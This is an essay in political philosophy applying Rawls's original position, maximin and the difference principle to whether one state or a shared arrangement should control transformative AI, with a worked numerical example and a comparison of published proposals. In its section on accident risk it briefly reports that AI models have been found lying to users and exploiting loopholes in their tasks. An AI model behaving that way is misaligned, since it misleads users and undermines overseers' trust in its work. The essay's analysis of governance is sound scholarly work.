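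Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever political views they start with. Three of their desiderata, or desirable features of a policy, concern allocation:

- Universal benefit: everyone exposed to the risks should get a share of the gains. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her part of the risk.
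- "Epsilon-magnanimity": a tiny fraction of a vast economy should go to widely accepted ends, such as a basic income for everyone. If 0.1% of a very rich state's output could end poverty, it matters much more that the state gives 0.1% than that it gives 10%.
- Continuity: the transition should not concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power more than necessary.

Bostrom and colleagues also apply the veil to power. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power, although the expected number of lives is the same (0.1 × 10 = 1). They explain this preference by saying that each additional unit of power is worth less to a typical person. But running one's own life also differs in kind from running somebody else's, and this would be true even if additional power did not decline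 in value. They conclude that everyone should keep some guaranteed power or inalienable rights. This would limit a dominant state, but it need not give everyone a say over the state's AI.

Bostrom and colleagues want the process of governing AI to be wise, technically informed, fast and decisive, and able to adapt old rules to new circumstances. None of these requires many people to take part, and the need for speed could count against broad participation. They note that political participation can provide information, ensure that decisions reflect people's interests, or be valuable in itself. A superintelligent system might collect this information and predict people's preferences without asking anyone. A case for giving people a say therefore can't rest only on the idea that they know their own interests best.

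### Control as part of the basic structure

None of these authors uses the global original position to argue for a claim to a say over AI, but their work suggests how one might. The argument would start from what a state with unipolar control could do. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence might become a world government in practice. If its systems improved quickly enough, it could automate almost the entire economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing comparable systems. They call this speculative, but think the evidence is too weak to rule it out.

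Samuel Freeman objected to a global difference principle on the grounds that no authority could make and adjust the laws that distribute wealth around the world. A state in the position MacAskill and Hadshar describe could do this. It could decide which countries got access to the AI systems and on what terms, and require changes to their property or trade laws in return. Its decisions would shape people's life prospects from birth, and Rawls started with the basic structure because it has that effect. Many statists should find this relevant too, since they tie the demands of justice to coercive authority.

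In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) describe what this could mean for people in poorer countries. In their worst scenario, AI makes most human labour unnecessary, political power is concentrated in a few regions, and other populations lose their leverage because nobody needs their work or their markets. Lechuga López and Lara think an intensified version of present inequalities is more likely. But in the worst scenario, people would lose any claim that depends on mutually beneficial trade just when they most needed it, while a claim based on the power that others have over their lives would survive. Lechuga López and Lara also expect elites in poor countries to remain well connected, which is another reason for the parties to represent persons rather than peoples.

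This basic structure does not exist yet, as a critic could point out, but the parties are choosing whether to allow it. The more serious limitation is that the argument depends on how powerful the leading state becomes. If other countries could copy its systems within months, its lead would resemble an ordinary advantage in trade, and Freeman's objection would still largely apply.

### Whether the liberty principle decides first

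Whether a say over AI is more like the right to vote or like authority within an organisation plausibly depends on what is being controlled. A company that decides how its navigation software works has authority over its employees and products. A government that could use AI to decide which weapons another country may have, or which laws that country's parliament may pass, would exercise political power over that country's people.

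As Rost explains, Rawls thought political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Rawls was writing about the citizens of one state, but a party that doesn't know its nationality cannot assume it will be among those who elect the government that has the AI. It has the same reason to protect its political liberties against a foreign government as against its own. If Rawls's first principle applies globally, everyone subject to that government's power should have equal political liberties, and the parties should settle this before they compare levels of welfare.

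Rawls would have resisted this step. In his Law of Peoples, he tolerates societies that do not give their members equal votes, and he does not apply the first principle to relations between peoples. The step therefore requires both the global original position and the claim that unipolar control amounts to government.

Even then, it is unclear what equal liberty would require. The first principle gives liberties to persons, so an effective say for states is at best a rough substitute. A seat for a dictator does nothing for the dictator's subjects. One vote per country would also be very unequal, since according to MacAskill and Hadshar it would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. But one vote per person might reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens,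 so they prefer fixed votes weighted by country. Those weights could become unfair as populations changed.

Rawls also allows exceptions to the priority of liberty in extenuating circumstances, and extreme poverty might qualify. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one in ten people live on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. Someone who can't feed a child could reasonably care more about food than about a vote on AI. But the leading state would have to show that people must choose between the two, and if it could afford to feed them, it could presumably do so without ruling them.

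Safety is a harder case, because personal security is a basic liberty. Bostrom and colleagues want some actor or actors to be able to stabilise the world if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic. This might require global surveillance, strict secrecy about dangerous technology, or a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A ban on dangerous AI research could meet Rawls's condition that limits on liberty be the same for everyone, provided it also bound the leading state. Exempting that state would violate the condition unless the exemption were the only way to avoid the catastrophe.

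The parties could not choose by the first principle alone when every available arrangement carries some risk of tyranny or disaster. They would also need a way to compare those risks.

### Domination by a generous state

Another argument for giving people a say over AI does not depend on the priority of liberty. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably but is still unfree, because the master could choose to become cruel or sell the slave to somebody else.

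Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent AI governor would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions. The same reasoning applies to a government that controls such a system. A parliament whose country relied on that government for medicines might drop a bill to avoid displeasing it, even if the government had never threatened anyone.

People could share in the benefits of AI without sharing control over it. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues say that their minimum of generosity could come about either because many actors have some influence over the future or because one extremely powerful actor is generous. Both might give people the same income, but only the first would give them any protection if the powerful changed their minds.

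Rawls's parties have no separate interest in non-domination, but they want secure liberties and the social conditions of self-respect, and a foreign government that can overrule their country at will undermines both. A stronger objection is that powerful states can already do great harm to weak ones. If the capacity to do harm is enough for domination, much of the world is already dominated, and AI would change only the degree. That change could still be large, because powerful states today have to consider rivals, trading partners and the damage they would suffer in a war, whereas a state with unipolar control over AI would have little need to.

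The argument also doesn't prove that domination is worse than every alternative. A reliable and generous master might be preferable to a war between equals. But the argument does establish that generosity alone can't justify unipolar control. It also supports the power to contest decisions more directly than it supports an equal vote. Pettit rejects a world state as infeasible and recommends international forums and alliances of weaker states that can resist stronger ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Two rival AI powers might reduce domination by checking each other, even if they agreed on nothing, but each could also dominate the countries around it.

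### Rawls and Kant on world government

People who want a global say over AI may seem to be asking for a world government, which Rawls opposed. He meant a unified regime with the legal powers central governments normally have. Following Kant, he thought it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars as regions tried to win their freedom.

Kant preferred a world of separate states, despite the danger of war, to their fusion by "one power overgrowing the rest". Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, reconstructs two reasons. First, a ruler with rivals has to leave people enough freedom to develop trade and industry, or the state falls behind, whereas the ruler of a world state has no rivals. Second, a world state's affairs would be so remote from ordinary life that people would lose interest in debating them, and public debate was Kant's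 main hope for restraining rulers. AI could make the first problem worse, because a government that did not need its people's labour would have less reason to leave them free. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could also help a regime survive without public support.

These are reasons to fear unipolar control at least as much as control by an international body. Fang cites historical work showing that "universal monarchy" could mean a supreme power that intervened in the affairs of every state, whatever its form of government. A single state with a decisive advantage in AI would fit that description better than the United Nations does. To be consistent, someone who rejects a world government on Kant's grounds should also worry about one country acquiring the same power.

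But the objection also tells against some forms of shared control. Imagine an international agency that owned all the most capable systems and had its own means of enforcement. It would have no outside rival, and a faction that captured it could rule everyone. MacAskill and Hadshar give a simple model in which each national leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If leaders of four countries would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If any three of the four were enough, it would be

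4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 0.0272,

or about 2.7%. Both figures assume that the leaders' ambitions are independent, which is doubtful when similar political movements win power in several countries at once. Sharing reduces the danger in this model, but how much depends on the voting rules.

Sharing control among fewer parties does less for everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China, partly because an agreement with fewer parties can respond faster. Control would be shared, but most of the world's people would have little say in it. Outsiders would have less to fear because the agreement aims to prevent superintelligence rather than use it. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition of democracies for a project that would build the technology.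 Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, but authoritarian ones would get little formal power.

They argue that a global democracy is probably infeasible and would add relatively little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Counting orders of magnitude may be a fair way to measure the range of moral views, but it is a poor way to measure what the excluded people could object to, since each of them lacks a say however many others have one. Behind a global veil, a party would have to consider that it was more likely to be outside the coalition than inside.

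Rawls's objection to a world state does not rule out international institutions stronger than today's. He accepted that an organisation like an idealised United Nations could condemn serious injustices, impose sanctions and, in grave cases, authorise military intervention. Pogge would divide sovereignty between levels, with a world body having final authority over some matters and states over others. An AI agreement on this model might let an international body inspect and license the most powerful systems while leaving taxes, schools and most other decisions to states.

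Scholars dispute whether Kant supports Rawls here. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, challenges the standard view that Kant rejected a world federation as an ideal, and Fang reports that she reads Kant's warning as being about a world state created by force. Fang replies that a state's origins don't determine how despotic it is. Rawls's worry can be right on either reading, because it is a prediction about how a world government would behave. No world government has ever existed, so the evidence is indirect. The practical difficulty is that an inspectorate would need force of its own, or help from states that had it, to shut down a data centre in the leading state.

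## What are the parties choosing between, and what do they know?

### A rule without names

Rawls gives his parties a list of principles to choose from and sets conditions on what can go on it. One condition is that a principle must be general, meaning it can't contain a proper name or a description rigged to fit one person or group. For example, Rawls excludes a rule that everyone must serve the interests of Pericles because it names its beneficiary, even though everyone could obey it. "The United States should control transformative AI" fails because it names a country, and a rule giving control to any federal republic with fifty states fails because its description is rigged to fit that country.

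The parties couldn't make much use of such a rule anyway, because the veil hides more than their own nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Rawls's "thick" veil with the "thin" one in utilitarian theories, where an impartial chooser knows everything about the world except who they are. Behind a thin veil, a party would know which state leads in AI and how its government behaves, and might decide that state could be trusted. Behind the thick veil, the party doesn't know whether the leader is a democracy or a dictatorship, so it can choose only a rule, such as "whoever gets there first keeps control", and must be willing to live under whichever state gets there first.

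Rawls prefers the thick veil partly because existing institutions shape what people want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a law that gives equal weight to everyone's preferences can still be unjust if many people have learned racist preferences from living in a segregated society. Citizens of a powerful country may likewise have learned to see its leadership as natural, and a chooser who took that attitude as given would count it in the country's favour.

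The thick veil also hides facts that seem relevant, such as whether the leading state has independent courts. The parties can account for these facts with a conditional rule, for example that a state may keep control only if its courts can stop its government. Once the veil was lifted, people could check whether a real state met this condition. Rawls's procedure allows this, since the parties choose principles first and a constitution and laws afterwards.

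On a strict reading, Rawls's parties wouldn't know that they lived near the time of transformative AI, because they don't know their generation or how advanced their society is. But choosing who controls AI is more like choosing a constitution than choosing first principles, so it seems fair to tell the parties that the technology is possible and that one state might lead, as long as they don't learn which state or when. Gabriel also expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for AI in different cases. Hiding their generation still matters, because a party who might be born two centuries into one state's rule has a reason to ask whether that rule can end.

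Rawls also requires that the principles be public. The parties assume that everyone will know the rule they choose, so they have to consider how people will react to it. If governments know that the first to build the technology is allowed to keep control of it, those with a chance of being first have a reason to hurry.

It is debatable whether this rule belongs on the list. Rawls excludes "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice, and he objects to trial by combat because it settles claims by force. A race for a decisive strategic advantage looks similar, since the winner keeps control because nobody can take it away. Patent law also rewards whoever is first, and a defender might compare the rule to it, but patents expire and courts that the inventor doesn't control can cancel them.

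Even so, it is better to keep the rule on the list. Excluding it by definition would convince nobody who favours it, and the rule is close to what would happen if the parties agreed on nothing. Rawls calls that outcome the no-agreement point. In his theory it is general egoism, where everyone pursues their own interests as they please. For AI it would be a race without rules, and the parties can compare every other option with that.

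### Races, accidents and unchecked power

The parties know that rivals can end up in a race that none of them wants. Each may prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone loses its lead and leaves the danger largely unchanged. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes AI developers who fear a catastrophe as stuck in this kind of collective action problem. It reports that Elon Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen with or without him. The parties can use this reasoning because it applies to any rivals in that position. They can't use the proposal's November 2025 estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, because it concerns two particular countries at a particular time.

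The parties can also know why powerful AI might cause an accident. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process that adjusts billions of numbers, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the system acts as it does. Developers have found their models lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks, despite efforts to prevent this. These findings show that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers intend, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

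From their knowledge of politics, the parties could know that secrecy can weaken checks on power, even in a democracy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. The parties wouldn't know about Truman, only the generalisation that such cases support.

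*An international project to develop AGI*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing its power to the others and would insist on checks. This is plausible, but it assumes that the members have enough leverage to get those checks.

All this experience comes from governments that needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. A government with automated security would need them much less, so unchecked power over AI is probably more dangerous than past experience suggests. The parties can't infer from that experience how much more dangerous it is, or how often a state with such power would treat foreigners well.

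### Disputed forecasts

Rawls lets the parties use any general facts, but he prefers principles that rest on simple ones. He thinks people who live under a principle should be able to see the grounds for it, and he considers it a drawback if a principle depends on elaborate calculations about many theoretical possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the scientific knowledge available to the parties as relatively uncontroversial. Forecasts about AI are much more controversial than, say, the theory of supply and demand.

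The proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence collects some of these forecasts. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to extinction.

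Forethought's note, by contrast, describes how its author became more hesitant about an international project after first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives seemed more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The parties can hardly treat any of these forecasts as established when one informed person's view changed this much within a single project.

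If the parties nevertheless accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, they would choose a halt almost regardless of their views on justice, and anyone who considered extinction very unlikely could ignore the result. The veil removes the bias that comes from knowing one's own position, but it can't settle a dispute about how AI will behave. Leaving the forecasts out doesn't solve the problem either, because a party who ignored safety would in effect assume that every arrangement is equally safe, which is also a disputed forecast.

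A better approach is to tell the parties that experts disagree and roughly how widely. They could then look for a rule acceptable across most of the range of forecasts, or one that depends on later evidence, such as a halt that ends once AI systems pass an agreed safety test. The parties might not reach the single unanimous answer Rawls wanted, but their answer would have some authority for people who disagree about the forecasts.

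### Five options

Most published proposals name countries, so the parties would have to consider a general version of each proposal. The simplest is control by one state. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 for an American project modeled on the Manhattan Project, competing with a similar one in China. The general version is that the first state to develop transformative AI keeps control of it.

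Forethought proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would have 52%, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds. The other founders would have 15% between them, which with the United States' share makes 67%, just enough to pass a major decision.

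The parties could choose "democracies and essential chip suppliers" without naming anyone. But the suppliers get their seats partly because they could threaten to withhold equipment, and Rawls wanted to exclude that kind of bargaining power. Forethought concedes that the plan under-represents most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the best the United States would accept. The draft treaty is temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever comes first.

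A joint international project would include rivals as well as allies. Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed one in 2023 to avoid a race. Forethought thinks a version led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than its coalition and more likely to include China, but also less feasible. It thinks the UN version would make more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council. The parties behind the veil don't know which governments would refuse to join today, so feasibility matters to them only if it reflects a lasting fact about states.

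Bostrom proposes widely held ownership. One or more companies would develop transformative AI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Each company would still obey the laws of its host country, whose government could stop it from releasing a dangerous product but would promise not to seize it.

Bostrom compares this with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the figure would be

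1 − 0.042 = 0.958,

or about 0.96. Shareholding is therefore slightly less unequal, even before taxes on the company's profits pay for public services. However, Rawls's parties don't envy one another, so they care about what they would have themselves rather than about the coefficient. Someone too poor to buy shares gets no direct say under either arrangement. Bostrom acknowledges this, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on poor people's behalf.

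The last option is an agreed halt. Under the proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence, states would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers had passed this limit by 2025. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model just behind the frontier, took about four times as many operations to train. Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems but would lose the benefits of more capable ones, possibly for decades.

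### A worked example

A simplified example reduces the choice to unipolar or shared control. The first option is unipolar if the leading state's advantage is decisive. The coalition and the joint project share control, at least among their members. Widely held ownership could be either, depending on whether the host government can seize the company. A halt doesn't fit either category well, because it gives up most of the gains that the other options would divide.

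The numbers are invented and measure how well a person's life goes, on one scale for everyone. The leading state has 4% of the world's people, close to the actual American share. If it has unipolar control, its citizens get 100, while outsiders get 80 if it governs them well (probability *b*) and 10 if it does not. Under shared control, everyone gets 70. A catastrophe would leave everyone with 0, whoever was in control.

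| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar control: the leading state's citizens (4%) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unipolar control: everyone else (96%), if governed well | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Unipolar control: everyone else (96%), if governed badly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared control: everyone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Probability of catastrophe under unipolar control | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe under shared control | 0 | 20% | 5% |

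The values from 10 to 100 apply only if there is no catastrophe, and *b* is the probability of good government given that there is none. Outsiders do better under a good unipolar government than under shared control, perhaps because one government can make decisions faster. If they did worse, the only benefit of unipolar control for 96% of the world's people would be greater safety in case 2.

Case 2 fits a world where a single state can slow down safely once it is ahead, while a shared project leaks its secrets or its members can't agree on when to stop. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But this advantage comes from having no competitors, so an international project with a monopoly would have it too. Case 3 fits a world where states competing for unipolar control neglect safety to stay ahead, while an agreement to share control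 removes the reason to race. Experts disagree about which world is more likely, so the example includes both.

The example favors control by the leading state by assuming that its citizens always get 100 unless there is a catastrophe, although their own government might turn its AI against them. It also favors shared control by assuming that it never becomes tyrannical, although a faction might capture it. The example ranks a catastrophe below bad government, but someone who would rather die than live under a tyrant might disagree. The value of *b* is left open because no state has ever had this kind of power, and the parties can't tell from their general knowledge how well such a state would treat outsiders.

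## What would a worst-case rule choose?

Rawls did not recommend maximin for most decisions. He thought it was usually more natural to weigh each outcome by its probability. Drawing on the economist William Fellner, he gave three conditions that make maximin plausible:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- Maximin secures a minimum good enough that the person cares little about getting more.
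- The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The case for a worst-case rule is strongest when all the conditions hold together, and Rawls thought the original position met each of them to a high degree. He didn't apply them to AI, where they hold only in some circumstances.

### Unreliable probabilities

The parties have no reliable estimate of *b*, the chance that a state with unipolar control would govern outsiders well. Rawls requires probabilities in the original position to have some basis in known facts, so the parties can't give good and bad government equal chances just because they have no reason to think one more likely than the other.

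However, this condition holds less fully for AI than in Rawls's version, where the parties know so little that they can't even list the possible states of society. Parties choosing terms for AI know the options and some of the ways each could go wrong, but they can't work out from this whether *b* is 50% or 90%.

Not knowing the probabilities doesn't by itself lead to maximin. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, points out that a person could just as well choose the option with the best possible outcome. In case 1, where neither arrangement can cause a catastrophe, this rule would favour unipolar control, because a person could get 100 under it. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes several other rules, including one that minimises a person's greatest possible regret. In case 1, a party's regret could reach 60 if they chose unipolar control (getting 10 instead of 70)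 but only 30 if they chose shared control (getting 70 instead of 100), so this rule favours shared control.

The parties therefore need some reason to be cautious rather than optimistic. Peres mentions experiments in which people minded unknown odds less when they were assured that a random process, free of human interference, would settle the outcome. How outsiders fare under unipolar control would depend on a government's decisions, so people would probably be cautious about it. But the experiments don't show that they should be. Rawls's other two conditions provide better reasons for caution, and he later gave the condition about probabilities a fairly minor role.

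### A minimum that is good enough

Rawls illustrates maximin with three options. The first could result in a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200. The second could result in a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400. The third results in a gain of $500, $600 or $800, and maximin selects it because its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of the others. This choice makes sense for someone who needs $500 and has little use for more, because they avoid a serious loss and give up almost nothing they care about.

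Hubin doubts that people are often in this position. He says most Americans have more than any reasonable minimum, but they still regard a $5,000 raise as significantly better than a $500 one. If the minimum were high enough that nobody cared about getting more, it might be too high for any arrangement to guarantee.

His doubt applies to the material benefits of AI. In the worked example, someone who gets 100 instead of 70 is much better off, not just richer. If unipolar control brought a cure for a disease ten years earlier, people with the disease would care a great deal.

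The condition is more plausible for liberty. Rawls's minimum includes equal basic liberties, and because these have priority over economic gains, the parties wouldn't risk them to become richer. Someone who has enough to live on, in a country that no foreign government can overrule, might reasonably refuse to risk both for a chance of greater wealth. Shared control would then be good enough if it reliably protected people's liberties and gave them a decent income. A coalition of a few states might do neither for people outside it.

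Hubin also objects that maximin isn't the only rule that secures a minimum. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested guaranteeing everyone the minimum and then maximising utility. In case 1, both rules select shared control if the minimum is above 10 and no higher than 70, since only shared control guarantees it. If several arrangements met the minimum, the rules could select different ones, and Rawls's conditions wouldn't explain why the parties should then follow maximin.

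### Intolerable outcomes and case 1

If bad government under unipolar control involved anything like slavery or religious persecution, and nobody could ever remove it, the parties would surely find it intolerable. Shared control in case 1 has no comparably bad outcome, so Rawls's conditions hold reasonably well in that case.

The worst outcome in case 1 is 10 under unipolar control and 70 under shared control. Maximin therefore chooses shared control for any value of *b* that leaves bad government possible, even if the chance is one in a million. If good government were certain, the worst outcome under unipolar control would rise to 80, and maximin would choose unipolar control.

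Rawls discusses an example of how strange such a rule can be. One option gives either 0 or *n*, and the other gives either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 2, a cautious person might take the second option, which gives at least a half. If *n* is a million, that choice gives up any chance of a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Maximin recommends the second option in both cases.

Rawls replies that societies don't face such choices. He expects equal liberties, open positions and a competitive economy to keep inequalities within limits, so that large gains for some can't depend on tiny losses for others. This reply is less convincing for transformative AI, which could create much more wealth than any past economy and remove the competition that Rawls relied on.

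A better reply is that maximin's answer matters only when the conditions for using it are met. Suppose that bad government in case 1 left outsiders with 69 rather than 10. Parties using maximin would still choose shared control, and outsiders would give up a possible 80 to raise their worst outcome by one point. But 69 isn't intolerable, so the parties would have no good reason to use maximin. Hubin argues that it makes sense to give up a little to avoid a large loss only if the chance of that loss is more than negligible. The parties would therefore also have little reason to use maximin if they had strong evidence that *b* was 99.9999%, but they have no such evidence.

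### Terms that the losers could honour

Rawls has another argument for caution, which he calls the strains of commitment. The parties make a final agreement that will govern their whole lives, and they must be able to keep it even if they end up among the worst off. If they agree to terms they couldn't accept in that position, they haven't agreed in good faith.

People can rationally take some gambles that they couldn't agree to in good faith, because a gambler can try to escape the consequences of losing, while a party to an agreement has to accept them. *The Strains of Commitment* therefore treats this argument as independent of the case for maximin. The parties would have to reject unipolar control if they couldn't honour the result, even if it were the better bet.

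Rawls thinks it would be extremely hard for people to accept worse prospects throughout their lives because others gained more. Under a bad unipolar government, outsiders would have to accept such prospects and also regard the government's power as legitimate. Many would resist if they could. A party who knew this about people in general couldn't promise that, wherever they turned out to live, they would accept the rule "whoever gets there first keeps control".

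A state with a decisive strategic advantage could enforce the agreement by crushing any resistance. But Rawls wants principles that people come to support because the institutions built on them are good for everyone, and outsiders who obeyed out of fear wouldn't have this reason to support them.

Shared control also has strains, because a state that could have dominated the others would have to give up that chance. Rawls says that people who lose privileges when unjust institutions are reformed couldn't have kept their position anyway. But a state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to keep its position. Still, its citizens would get 70 under shared control in case 1, while outsiders could be left with 10 under unipolar control. The citizens would lose an advantage, but they wouldn't have to live under a government that nobody could restrain.

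### When both options can end in catastrophe

Catastrophe is more likely under shared control in case 2 and under unipolar control in case 3. The worst outcome is 0 under both arrangements in both cases, so maximin ranks the arrangements equally.

If two arrangements each leave some chance of human extinction, however small, they have the same worst outcome. A halt to AI development would also have this worst outcome if a state could cheat and build a dangerous system in secret. Rawls's conditions for using maximin also aren't met, because no arrangement guarantees a good enough minimum.

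The argument from the strains of commitment doesn't easily settle the matter either. Rawls says it would have to be set aside if every available option carried similar risks. Unipolar control still has an extra strain, since the survivors might have to live under a tyranny, whereas extinction would leave nobody to honour the agreement. But under shared control in case 2, people would have to accept a 20% risk of catastrophe that they could have reduced to 5%, and some might find that impossible too.

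The parties could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Rawls describes a similar version of the difference principle, which ranks arrangements that are equally good for the worst-off group by how well the second worst-off group does, and so on. Hubin extends this idea to maximin. In cases 2 and 3, the next-worst outcome is 10 under unipolar control and 70 under shared control, so this tie-breaker favors shared control in both.

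Comparing the next-worst outcomes ignores probabilities, which makes it a poor way to choose when the tied worst outcome could be everyone's death. In case 2, it accepts four times the risk of catastrophe. It would make the same choice even if the chance of catastrophe were 99% under shared control and one in a million under unipolar control.

A more sensible tie-breaker is to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible. The parties would then choose unipolar control in case 2 and shared control in case 3. They would need only a justified belief about which arrangement was safer, not exact probabilities.

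But this brings back the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid, and experts disagree about which arrangement is safer. Once the parties compare the chances of catastrophe, they also need a reason to ignore *b*. A strict rule of making catastrophe as unlikely as possible would require unipolar control in case 2 even if *b* were 0, meaning that every surviving outsider was governed badly. It would also require choosing a 5% risk over a 5.1% risk, however much liberty was lost.

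### How the difference principle differs from maximin

The difference principle is easy to confuse with maximin because both concern those who do worst. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls them "two very different things" and tries to defend the difference principle without relying on maximin. Maximin is about the worst outcome that could happen, whereas the difference principle is about the expectations of the worst-off group, meaning the primary goods that a typical member can look forward to.

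In case 1, people outside the leading state are the worst-off group under unipolar control. If we measure their prospects by expected value, they can look forward to

80*b* + 10(1 − *b*) = 10 + 70*b*.

Under shared control they get 70. Unipolar control gives them better prospects if 10 + 70*b* is greater than 70, which requires *b* to be above 6/7, or about 0.86. The difference principle would then permit unipolar control, but maximin would still reject it.

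The same calculation works when there is a risk of catastrophe. In case 2, outsiders can expect 0.95 × (10 + 70*b*) under unipolar control and 0.8 × 70 = 56 under shared control, so the difference principle permits unipolar control if *b* is above about 0.70. In case 3, unipolar control gives them only 0.8 × 80 = 64 even if good government is certain. Shared control gives them 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, so the principle favours shared control for any value of *b*.

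| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Shared | No answer | No answer |
| Maximin, with ties broken by the next-worst outcome | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Maximin, with ties broken by the lower risk of catastrophe | Shared | Unipolar | Shared |
| Difference principle, applied to outsiders' expected prospects | Unipolar if *b* is above 0.86 | Unipolar if *b* is above 0.70 | Shared |

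Rawls uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, to help explain why the parties would choose his two principles. Those principles, rather than maximin, then apply to institutions. So Rawls doesn't forbid hegemony just because the worst case under a hegemon is tyranny. A state that was very likely to govern outsiders well could satisfy the difference principle, even if its own citizens did better than anyone else.

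A Rawlsian who wants to rule out hegemony altogether needs a different argument. The priority of liberty would provide one if it applies between countries. Otherwise the Rawlsian has to argue that *b* is too low, which is a claim about how states behave that does not follow from the difference principle.

A critic could dispute this application of the principle by arguing that being governed well and being governed badly are different social positions, and that averaging them hides the people the principle is supposed to protect. On this view, we should judge a hegemon by how it actually governs, so one that left outsiders with 10 would be unjust even if it had been likely to govern well. This seems closer to Rawls's concern with the positions people actually occupy, but it doesn't help parties who have to choose before they know how the hegemon will govern.

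### Existential risk and equal political liberty

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), Porter and Gibbons argue that the danger of an existential catastrophe gives the parties a reason to drop the requirement of democracy from Rawls's first principle. They define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy people's ability to develop and use a sense of justice and to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, such as extinction or irreversible universal oppression.

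Since the parties don't know which generation they belong to, they want principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have neglected risks to its existence. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. They think the parties would be very concerned even if this estimate were several times too high.

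They then describe three weaknesses of democracies. Voters know little about politics because learning more takes time and effort, and one vote rarely matters. For similar reasons, voters have little incentive to reason carefully about what they do know. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with visible benefits now to those that prevent a disaster later. Choosing legislators by lot would remove the need to seek re-election, and giving better-informed voters more influence might lead to better decisions.

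Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that non-democratic systems would be safer. They compare the parties to a gambler who has no time to study the horses and sees a colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse condition, but the gambler has no particular reason to think so. The parties should therefore let societies try some non-democratic systems instead of ruling them all out in advance.

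One objection is that today's democracies generally do better than today's non-democracies. Porter and Gibbons reply that this may be due to liberal institutions rather than elections, and that most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so we can learn little from them about liberal systems that nobody has tried. This is a fair reply, but much of their case then depends on systems with no record.

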